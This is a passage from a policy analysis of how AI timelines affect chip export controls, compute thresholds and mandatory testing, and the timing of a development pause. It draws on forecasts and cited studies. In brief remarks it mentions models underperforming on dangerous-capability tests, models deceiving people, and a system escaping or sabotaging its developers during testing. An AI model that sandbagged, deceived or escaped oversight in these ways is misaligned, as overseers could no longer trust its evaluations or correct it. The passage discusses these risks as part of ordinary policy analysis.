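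Stockpiles can delay the effect of export controls. Before the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it from foreign suppliers, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, about two years after the ban.

Equipment controls take longer to have an effect because the machines already in China keep working. They mainly affect factories that China has yet to build or upgrade, and a chip factory takes two or three years to build even in Taiwan. But the effect also lasts longer. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Until then SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, will probably fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC.

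| Control | What delays its effect | Approximate lead time | When the effect may fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence | Months | When Chinese firms have enough chips of their own |
| AI chips | Chips already in use, smuggling | One to two years | When Chinese chips are good and plentiful enough |
| HBM | Stockpiles | About two years | Late 2020s, as Chinese memory production grows |
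| Chipmaking equipment | Machines already in China, time to build factories | Several years | After 2030 |

Loosening a control can take effect much faster than imposing one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes that a chip starts running about four months after its sale. A large shipment of H200s could therefore be in use within a year, while a new ban on lithography machines might make no difference until 2030. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 can call new equipment controls pointless and H200 sales dangerous without contradicting themselves.

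### Too late or irrelevant

David Manheim starts from the lead time of factories and argues that trying to change who makes chips would achieve little on either timeline. If AI takes off soon, companies have already settled where the chips will be. If AI develops gradually, adding perhaps 1 to 5% to annual economic growth by 2030, it hardly matters who makes the chips, because models will spread everywhere long before a difference in growth gives any country a decisive advantage. The countries that use AI most will gain most. A Chinese manufacturer that can run its factories with an American model will gain more than an American firm whose government forbids it to do the same.

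Manheim also doubts that anyone can keep chips from buyers who will pay enough. A ban works like a large tax, raising the price and making smuggling profitable. Cheap power can also partly offset less efficient chips. If electricity in China cost a quarter as much as in the West, chips a quarter as efficient would cost about the same to power. This matters more for running finished models than for training large ones.

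A specialist in export controls replied that "soon" and "gradually" leave out most of the next decade. China is unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so controls could matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2035. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, a country with ten times the computing power could run ten times as many AI agents. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of two or three years might be decisive. Controls can hinder China despite the leaks, just as sanctions hurt Russia in 2024 and 2025, when it still sold its oil but at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price.

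Manheim made his concession on export controls after this exchange, but he kept two of his doubts. On timelines of two to six years, he expects Chinese companies to get around an embargo by smuggling chips or renting them through proxies. On the very shortest timelines, he thinks the controls may do harm. The greatest danger then is losing control of AI, and avoiding it would take cooperation between the United States and China, which a fight over hardware makes harder. Controls would then be harmful at both ends of the range of timelines. This argument depends on whether the two countries could cooperate without the controls, and some people draw the opposite conclusion, that a lead in chips would let the United States slow down without falling behind.

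If advanced AI arrives after 2035, Manheim expects Chinese investment to swamp Western chip production. One critic replied that China would spend about $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, against roughly $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. Manheim answered that the balance will change over a decade, and the 2025 figures can't settle whether it will.

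### The case for loosening

Brookings says the case for selling H200s to China depends on the timeline. If superintelligence were close, and only the United States had the chips to build it, holding China back for a few years could give America a permanent economic and military lead, which would justify a heavy commercial loss. If superintelligence is not close, strict controls shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese companies whose chips are improving. Brookings also thinks the controls have had limited effect. DeepSeek and Alibaba built internationally popular models despite them, and the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5 entirely on domestic chips. Brookings compares GLM-5's coding ability to that of American models.

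In February 2026, Brookings judged that AI progress had plateaued and concluded that the government was right to loosen the controls. METR's findings at Anthropic, and the shorter forecasts that followed, have since made that premise outdated, so the same reasoning now supports loosening less strongly than it did in February.

The conditional argument could still be right, since progress may stall. But "not imminent" covers both a lasting plateau and superintelligence in, say, 2034. In a plateau, an American chip lead would bring little beyond sales and industrial strength. If superintelligence comes in 2034, the computing power each side has by then could matter enormously, so Brookings would need to show that selling chips now improves America's position in that year. The success of DeepSeek and GLM-5 is evidence that Chinese companies catch up easily, not that chip sales would improve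 that position. Sullivan and Feldman rightly treat the ease of catching up as a separate question from how far AI will go.

Loosening the controls would also win back the Chinese market only if Chinese companies are free to buy. When China approved some imports of the newly available chips, it attached limits meant to preserve its push for self-reliance. If the Chinese government will keep supporting Huawei whatever the United States does, the controls may already have done much of their long-run harm to the United States. In that case, someone could regret the 2022 decision and still oppose reversing it now.

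### When would the rival be better off?

Toby Ord expresses the long-run worry most clearly. In his Forethought essay, he writes that by 2035 the controls "may well have backfired", because China would have had a strong incentive to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He adds that the White House considered this possibility when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines. He doesn't estimate how likely the controls are to backfire.

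A simple calculation shows what the claim requires. The numbers are invented. Suppose that without controls a rival would have 40% as much computing power as the United States, and that the controls hold it to 10%. The rival then builds its own industry, and its level relative to the United States grows by 25% a year. After *T* years it stands at

10% × 1.25^*T*,

which reaches 40% when *T* = ln 4 / ln 1.25 ≈ 6.2. If transformative AI arrives in three years, the rival has about 20% instead of 40%, and the controls have halved its computing power. If it arrives in ten, the rival has about 93% and the controls have more than doubled it. For controls that began at the end of 2026, the crossing would come in early 2033, between Kokotajlo's median date and Ord's.

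The crossing date depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Annual growth in the rival's relative level | Years until it passes 40% |
|---|---|
| Zero or negative | Never |
| 10% | 14.5 |
| 25% | 6.2 |
| 50% | 3.4 |
| 100% | 2 |

These rates are harder to achieve than they look, because American computing power is growing too. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, a rival must expand its own more than threefold a year to gain 25% a year on the United States.

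The example also assumes the rival would stay at 40% without controls. China was investing heavily in chipmaking before 2022 and might have gained ground anyway. If the rival's level without controls rose by 10% a year from 40%, the crossing would come after nearly 11 years instead of six. Only growth that the controls cause counts as backfiring, and nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without them.

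### How much computing power China has

The example's starting point is close to reality. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. China therefore has about 14% as much as the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates a lower share by ownership, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

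The 40% is harder to check, but data-centre capacity gives a rough idea. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and 56 in the United States, which puts China at about 43% of the American level. The comparison is loose because much of that capacity serves ordinary computing, but it suggests that China is shorter of chips than of buildings or power.

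So far, the growth rate is the weak point in the claim that controls are backfiring. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and Huawei's chips are much weaker. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei would therefore make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty.

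Huawei's position may get worse before it improves. Only about 240,000 of this year's chips contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rest rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory, or on a slower type. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues on similar grounds for keeping the controls. It expects the best American chips to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027. Both forecasts rely partly on company roadmaps, which companies can miss or beat.

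After 2028 the outlook is less clear. China's main memory maker, CXMT, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 by 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia's output grows as fast from 2028 to 2030 as Epoch AI expects it to grow from 2026 to 2028, Huawei's output would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 to about 3 to 4% in 2030. That percentage would be growing by 70 to 100% a year, and at that pace it would reach 40% between about 2033 and 2035.

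This extrapolation is generous to Huawei. Its share would be growing quickly because it starts from almost nothing, and as memory becomes plentiful, its weaker logic dies become the main limit. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to stay about four years behind through 2030. But other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and in 2030 Huawei plans to start stacking logic dies, which would partly make up for SMIC's older machines. A crossing by 2035, as Ord suggests, is possible but would require several things to go right for China.

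The same gap shows up at single sites. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They concluded that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, roughly 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. The comparison helps show how large a model a company could train in one place. It is weaker evidence about China's total capacity, which can be spread over many smaller sites.

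### Smuggling works in both directions

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the computing power China had. Trade records show signs of this smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

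Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, more than five times the capacity that Cottier and Bye estimate for Horinger. Part of their evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Legal trade could explain some of that gap, since ordinary servers are legal to sell and the two governments record shipments differently. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade with Taiwan in China's figures but as trade with Malaysia in Taiwan's. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contain AI chips.

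Smuggling weakens the controls in the short run, as Manheim expected. It may also postpone the backfire, because a company that can get Nvidia chips needs Huawei's less. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If the November rule succeeds, China will have less computing power in 2027 and 2028, and Chinese AI companies will have a stronger reason to make Huawei's chips work. Tighter enforcement is therefore more attractive if timelines are short or medium, and riskier if they are long.

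### Good models on fewer chips

Chinese models are better than the computing figures would lead us to expect. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race", and Kimi K3's test results in July support that assessment. This looks like evidence that the controls have failed. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that chip scarcity probably spurred many of the efficiency gains that Chinese companies published openly.

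Even a company with a good model needs chips to serve customers, run large numbers of agents and test new ideas. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices explain part of that gap, and a shortage of chips may also contribute. If AI takes over most AI research, as METR's findings suggest it is beginning to, the number of agents and experiments a country can run may matter more than whether its best model is a few months behind. If timelines are short, the value of export controls depends largely on that possibility.

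Chinese chips have not fully replaced Nvidia's in training either. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Zhipu's later success with GLM-5 suggests that training on Chinese chips is getting easier.

### Signs of a backfire

Tom's Hardware links Huawei's growing AI chip sales to Nvidia's share of the Chinese market falling to zero, in *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that demand in China is so strong that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide. For now, the shortage keeps Huawei from competing with American companies abroad, but it also gives Huawei guaranteed customers and a reason to expand.

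The most lasting effect of the controls may be on software. Much of Nvidia's strength comes from CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. Leading AI companies have helped improve CUDA for years by pushing it to its limits. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies could do the same for Huawei's equivalent, CANN, now that the controls push more of their work onto Huawei's chips. CANN is still years behind, but if many developers learn to use it, they may stay with Huawei even after American chips become available again.

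Hugging Face notes that Chinese chip development has sped up as American controls have tightened. But demand for AI chips was soaring everywhere in the same years, so Huawei would probably have grown without any controls. Its growth is also weak evidence about whether it will overtake the level China would have reached by importing freely, and on current figures it is far below that level.

The equipment controls are the main reason. As long as SMIC cannot buy advanced lithography machines, extra orders bring Huawei money and experience, but not better transistors. A government that cared only about the years after 2035 might therefore sell China chips but withhold the machines, which would take customers from Huawei without making it easier for Huawei to improve its chips. A government that expects transformative AI by 2030 would want to withhold both. The first approach is risky because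 the ban on machines gives China a reason to develop lithography itself. If it succeeds in the early 2030s, the strongest constraint on its chip industry will disappear around the time people with long timelines expect the controls to matter.

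## How long do compute thresholds and mandatory tests stay useful?

Governments use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers to regulate. Anyone who trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations takes on legal duties, such as reporting to a regulator or testing the model for dangerous capabilities. A threshold is easy to apply while only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. It gets harder to apply as training becomes more efficient, so it suits short timelines better than long ones.

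### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the EU, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety and transparency documents | In force since January 2026 |

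The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

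California's SB 53 requires less, and the state Assembly's analysis calls it "very light-touch". Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Those with less revenue have lighter duties. The 10^26-operation threshold includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

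### Why thresholds suit short timelines

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is six operations per parameter per token of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

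*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, describes training compute as the best proxy now available for what a model will be able to do. More compute tends to produce more capable models. Outsiders such as cloud companies could check how much compute a developer used without seeing trade secrets, and because compute is expensive, a threshold applies mainly to developers who can afford to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A government that expects transformative AI within three years could therefore start regulating the companies most likely to build it almost at once.

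Regulators currently have to trust the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to verify those figures or to check that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. In November 2026, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

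### How fast a threshold ages

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the amount falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 / *g*^*T*

after *T* years. If efficiency triples each year, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 4 × 10^23 after five.

The tripling estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives that study's central estimate as a halving every 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 when all training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually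 be 60× per Year* gets 60 by weighting some capability levels more than others, but the median across levels is 16.

| Yearly factor | Operations needed after two years | After five years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^23 | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^21 | 1 year |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 7 months |

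If the compute needed to train a given capability falls at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, then five years from now, training a capability that only the richest companies can train today would take 10^21 operations. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could do that in about two days. If the compute needed fell 60-fold each year, a single H100 would take about five minutes, which is a good reason not to project the fastest estimates that far ahead.

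Even the middle of the table may be too pessimistic about long periods, because some efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern is general, developers with small budgets gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, and the compute needed for a dangerous model will fall more slowly as it nears what they can afford. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the conclusions about large models extrapolate across another five orders of magnitude.

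Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can reduce the compute needed for a given capability faster than the trend. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the original's training compute. If regulators count only the small model's own training, a distilled copy of a regulated model can fall far below the threshold. But distillation helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead, because somebody has to train the large model first.

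Developers can also spend compute on running a model instead of training it, by letting it reason for longer or having it produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations but might need only 10^24 if the model does more work on each question. That is below every threshold in the laws above, none of which covers the compute spent on running models. Each answer then costs more, however, so anyone using such a model on a large scale still needs a lot of chips. Cloud companies could watch for such use. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor or control how models are run and finds that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a technically capable state.

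### Raising or lowering the threshold

A regulator who wants to update a compute threshold has to decide what it is for. The threshold must rise over time to single out the most advanced models, but fall to keep covering every model with a certain dangerous capability.

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Suppose the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was right both for tracking the frontier and for covering a given level of capability when negotiators settled on it in 2023. By 2026, it would have had to rise to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to keep pace with the frontier, but fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering the same capability if efficiency triples each year, or to 10^22 FLOP if efficiency grows tenfold each year. The threshold needed to track the frontier is now at least 3,000 times the one needed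 to cover the same capability.

Because the threshold hasn't changed, the law covers more ordinary models and could still miss dangerous ones. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 operations within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took only 10^24 operations to train. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could and should classify ESM3 as a systemic risk anyway, because the Act also lets it designate models below the threshold. Whether ESM3 is that dangerous is debatable, and can't be determined from its training compute.

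Lowering the threshold creates different problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 operations and regulate it from 10^22, which is about a thirtieth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in 2020. It would also regulate any cluster of sixteen H100s, including those at many universities and start-ups. *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that compute rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

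To avoid this, Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models rather than to track a fixed capability. That keeps the number of regulated companies small, and it makes sense if the main danger comes from new capabilities. But it does nothing about last year's dangerous capability once hundreds of developers can reproduce it. How much this matters depends partly on defence. A model that can find security holes is less dangerous after defenders have used a better one to fix them, but better models may not offer the same protection against biological weapons.

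The two aims differ little over two years but greatly over ten. If the timeline is short, a government can set a compute threshold near the frontier and accept some errors. If it is long, an unchanged threshold could put most of its burden on ordinary models, miss many of the dangerous ones, and may then do more harm than good.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to regulate, but nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and change is difficult. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Early rules may entrench weak measures, but waiting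 for better evidence may expose people to serious harm.

Mandatory tests before release measure what a model can do, while training compute is only a rough indicator of it. A developer who finds that a model can help someone build a weapon can fix the problem before millions of people have access. A legal requirement also applies to competitors, so a cautious company doesn't lose customers by taking an extra month to test. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 may not have time to wait for better tests.

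The objection is that nobody yet knows what tests a model should have to pass. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Tests also cover only dangers somebody has thought of, so a pass can create false confidence. And governments have few people to check the results. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect, as Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On long timelines, small developers could spend years paying for tests designed for 2026 models.

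The EU has already had trouble of this kind with its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to work out the technical details. These bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep updated. Legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models and relies on a code of practice instead. The EU clearly legislated before it knew how companies should comply. But it amended the law less than two years after publishing it, which suggests that early mistakes aren't always permanent, though postponing duties is probably easier than adding them.

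An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required yearly audits by outside experts, but the California Assembly delayed them until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, the delay would do little harm and might produce much better audits. If it arrives in 2028, the audits would start two years too late. The final law has no audit requirement.

Much also depends on what the law requires. A law that forbids release until a model passes a test needs a sound pass mark, because a bad one can block useful models or let dangerous models through. A law that only requires developers to run tests and publish the results can work without a pass mark, and it gives regulators some of the evidence they lack. The weaker law is therefore less risky if timelines turn out to be long, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly on the tests.

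### Adjustable thresholds, capabilities and large firms

One remedy is to let officials change the compute threshold without passing a new law. The EU AI Act tells the Commission to update its threshold when technology makes that necessary, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) praises this because it needs no full vote in Parliament. The power has been hard to use. By July 2025 the Commission was planning an update, and France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. In April 2026, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. California's legislature has kept the decision for itself. The state's Department of Technology will only recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025)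 explains.

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about thirtyfold during an eighteen-month review. A formula could lower the threshold automatically, but someone would have to choose the rate, and Epoch AI's 80% interval implies a cut of anywhere from fourfold to 2,500-fold over two years. Companies also plan training runs far in advance and need to know which rules will apply.

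A second remedy is to base duties on what a model can do. Xavier recommends "if-then" rules, under which stricter controls start automatically once a model shows certain capabilities. Such rules don't become outdated when training gets cheaper, and they apply equally to distilled models and to models that reason for longer. But a regulator has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies. Testing every model would be expensive, so the regulator needs a less expensive way to choose which to test first, and training compute is still the obvious candidate. Developers can also train models to do well on known tests, or badly on tests for dangerous skills. And the results usually come after training, when the company already has the model and can use it internally.

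A related option is to count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. This is sensible for harms that grow with use, such as bias, but it would miss a model that helps a handful of people make a pathogen.

The third remedy is to regulate large companies instead of individual models, as SB 53 does in part with its $500 million revenue test. A company can't escape a revenue test by training more efficiently or by using more compute to run its models, and revenue is easier to audit than computing operations. This works well if the largest firms build transformative AI soon, but less well if small firms can build it later. In the text of the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks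 and require further legislation. Even now, a new laboratory with billions from investors but no products would fall below the revenue threshold.

How much it helps to combine criteria depends on whether the law requires all of them or any one. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers who meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so they don't apply to a rich company that has kept all its models under 10^26 operations, or to a start-up with a huge model and little revenue. The EU AI Act covers a model if it passes the compute threshold or if the Commission decides it is capable enough. That leaves fewer gaps, but covering a model below the threshold depends on officials noticing it in time.

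## Should AI development be paused now, later or not at all?

A pause would stop companies from building more capable models, which thresholds and tests still allow. The case for a pause depends heavily on the timeline. If transformative AI is close, a pause gives safety researchers more time when they have the most relevant models to study, though the country that pauses may lose its lead over rivals. If transformative AI is decades away, a pause today delays useful products, and researchers learn little from it about the systems that will eventually be dangerous. The pause may also use up political support that campaigners will need later, and let chips pile up so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

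### Halting, pausing and pacing

A halt stops all frontier development. PauseAI US, the campaign group that Holly Elmore leads, wants a halt that lasts until it is safe to proceed. A conditional pause lets companies continue development until their models approach a specified capability, such as doing AI research without human help. Pacing uses rules to slow development without stopping it.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., August 2026) sets out four options for the American government. The simplest is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. It could instead set minimum shares, for example 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that safety research, so they would have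 less reason to use it to improve capabilities. The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The most demanding option is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, enforced by independent assessors. That example limit is not very strict, since 1% a month compounds to about 11% a year.

The group, which advocates a slowdown, would generally start with the simplest option and move on to more complex ones. But it thinks the government might do better to skip the halt if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away.

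### Six months now or six months later

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" for such research, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei gives opposite advice for 2023 and 2026 because researchers can now learn much more from the models.

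The same reasoning applies to a six-month halt in the future.

| | Halt now, dangerous capability a year away | Halt now, dangerous capability 15 years away | Halt just before dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to study | Close relatives of the dangerous ones | Possibly a different design | Nearly the dangerous system itself |
| AI help with safety research | Substantial | Much less than later models could give | The most at any safe date |
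| Effect on the lead | Rivals catch up shortly before it matters | Rivals catch up, with years left to regain the lead | Rivals catch up when it matters most |
| Likeliest failure | The hardest problems appear only after the halt | Governments decide that the halt was pointless | Nobody recognises the moment in time |

An early halt would be useful for work that doesn't need advanced models. During a six-month halt, a government could hire inspectors and pass a law, and companies could improve their security. The halt would help most if timelines are short, because on a long timeline people could make these preparations without it.

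The benefits lost to a halt depend less on when it happens. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a six-month delay would lead to about 31 million additional deaths, whether the halt took place in 2027 or 2040. The real figure would be lower, since new treatments need trials and take years to reach everyone. A halt today would also delay the next generation of ordinary AI products, and on long timelines that may be its main effect.

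The late halt looks better in the table but is much harder to carry out. Companies may reach a dangerous capability internally before outsiders know about it, and faster AI research leaves less time between the first warning and the danger. If governments are likely to act too late, a less useful halt that they can start today may be the better choice.

### Bostrom's model

Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate the best date. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of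 killing everyone, launching now beats never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%.

This result is more a consequence of the premises than a recommendation. The formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, and few would accept those certain deaths so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years. It also gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom notes that if future generations count and delay lowers existential risk, very long delays can be best. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the analysis leaves out other important factors.

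The more relevant question is how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit from it. In a simple version of the model, the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, and the risk of catastrophe falls at a constant proportional rate *k*. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

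(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

The table uses Bostrom's life expectancies, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. The starting risk of 50% and the halving times are illustrative.

| Time for the risk to halve | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7% | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 6.5% | 5.9 years |
| 7 years | 20% | 9.5 years |
| 20 years | 41% | 5.9 years |
| 50 years | 62% | None |

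Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom's own tables follow the same pattern, and his best delays are usually under ten years. In this version, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delays, as does assuming that people value each extra year of life less the more years they already have.

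In the fuller model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, so progress is moderate. Once they have the system itself, Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. Progress then slows, and after several more years it becomes very slow. He tries scenarios in which AGI is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away. For a wide range of risks, the best plan is to pause briefly after AGI becomes possible but before anyone deploys it widely, often for a few months or a few years.

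When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker change how soon AGI arrives, the best strategy is often to speed up the early phase and save the waiting for later, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one result, AGI is five years away by default, but the best time to launch is after only 1.3 years.

The best pause therefore comes at about the same stage of development in all these scenarios, but the timeline determines whether we have reached that stage. If AGI is almost here, the recommended pause would start almost immediately. If AGI is 20 years away, a pause today would come during the phase that Bostrom would often rather shorten.

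Bostrom also considers a case where nobody knows how risky the system is and safety tests give imperfect information. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, with no date fixed in advance. This only works if companies and governments are willing to act on bad results.

Much of the conclusion depends on the assumption that safety research progresses fastest right after AGI arrives. This is plausible, but nobody has observed it. The model also places all the risk from AI at the moment of launch, but a dangerous system could escape or sabotage its developers' work during testing. If that risk is large, the pause should start before anyone builds the system.

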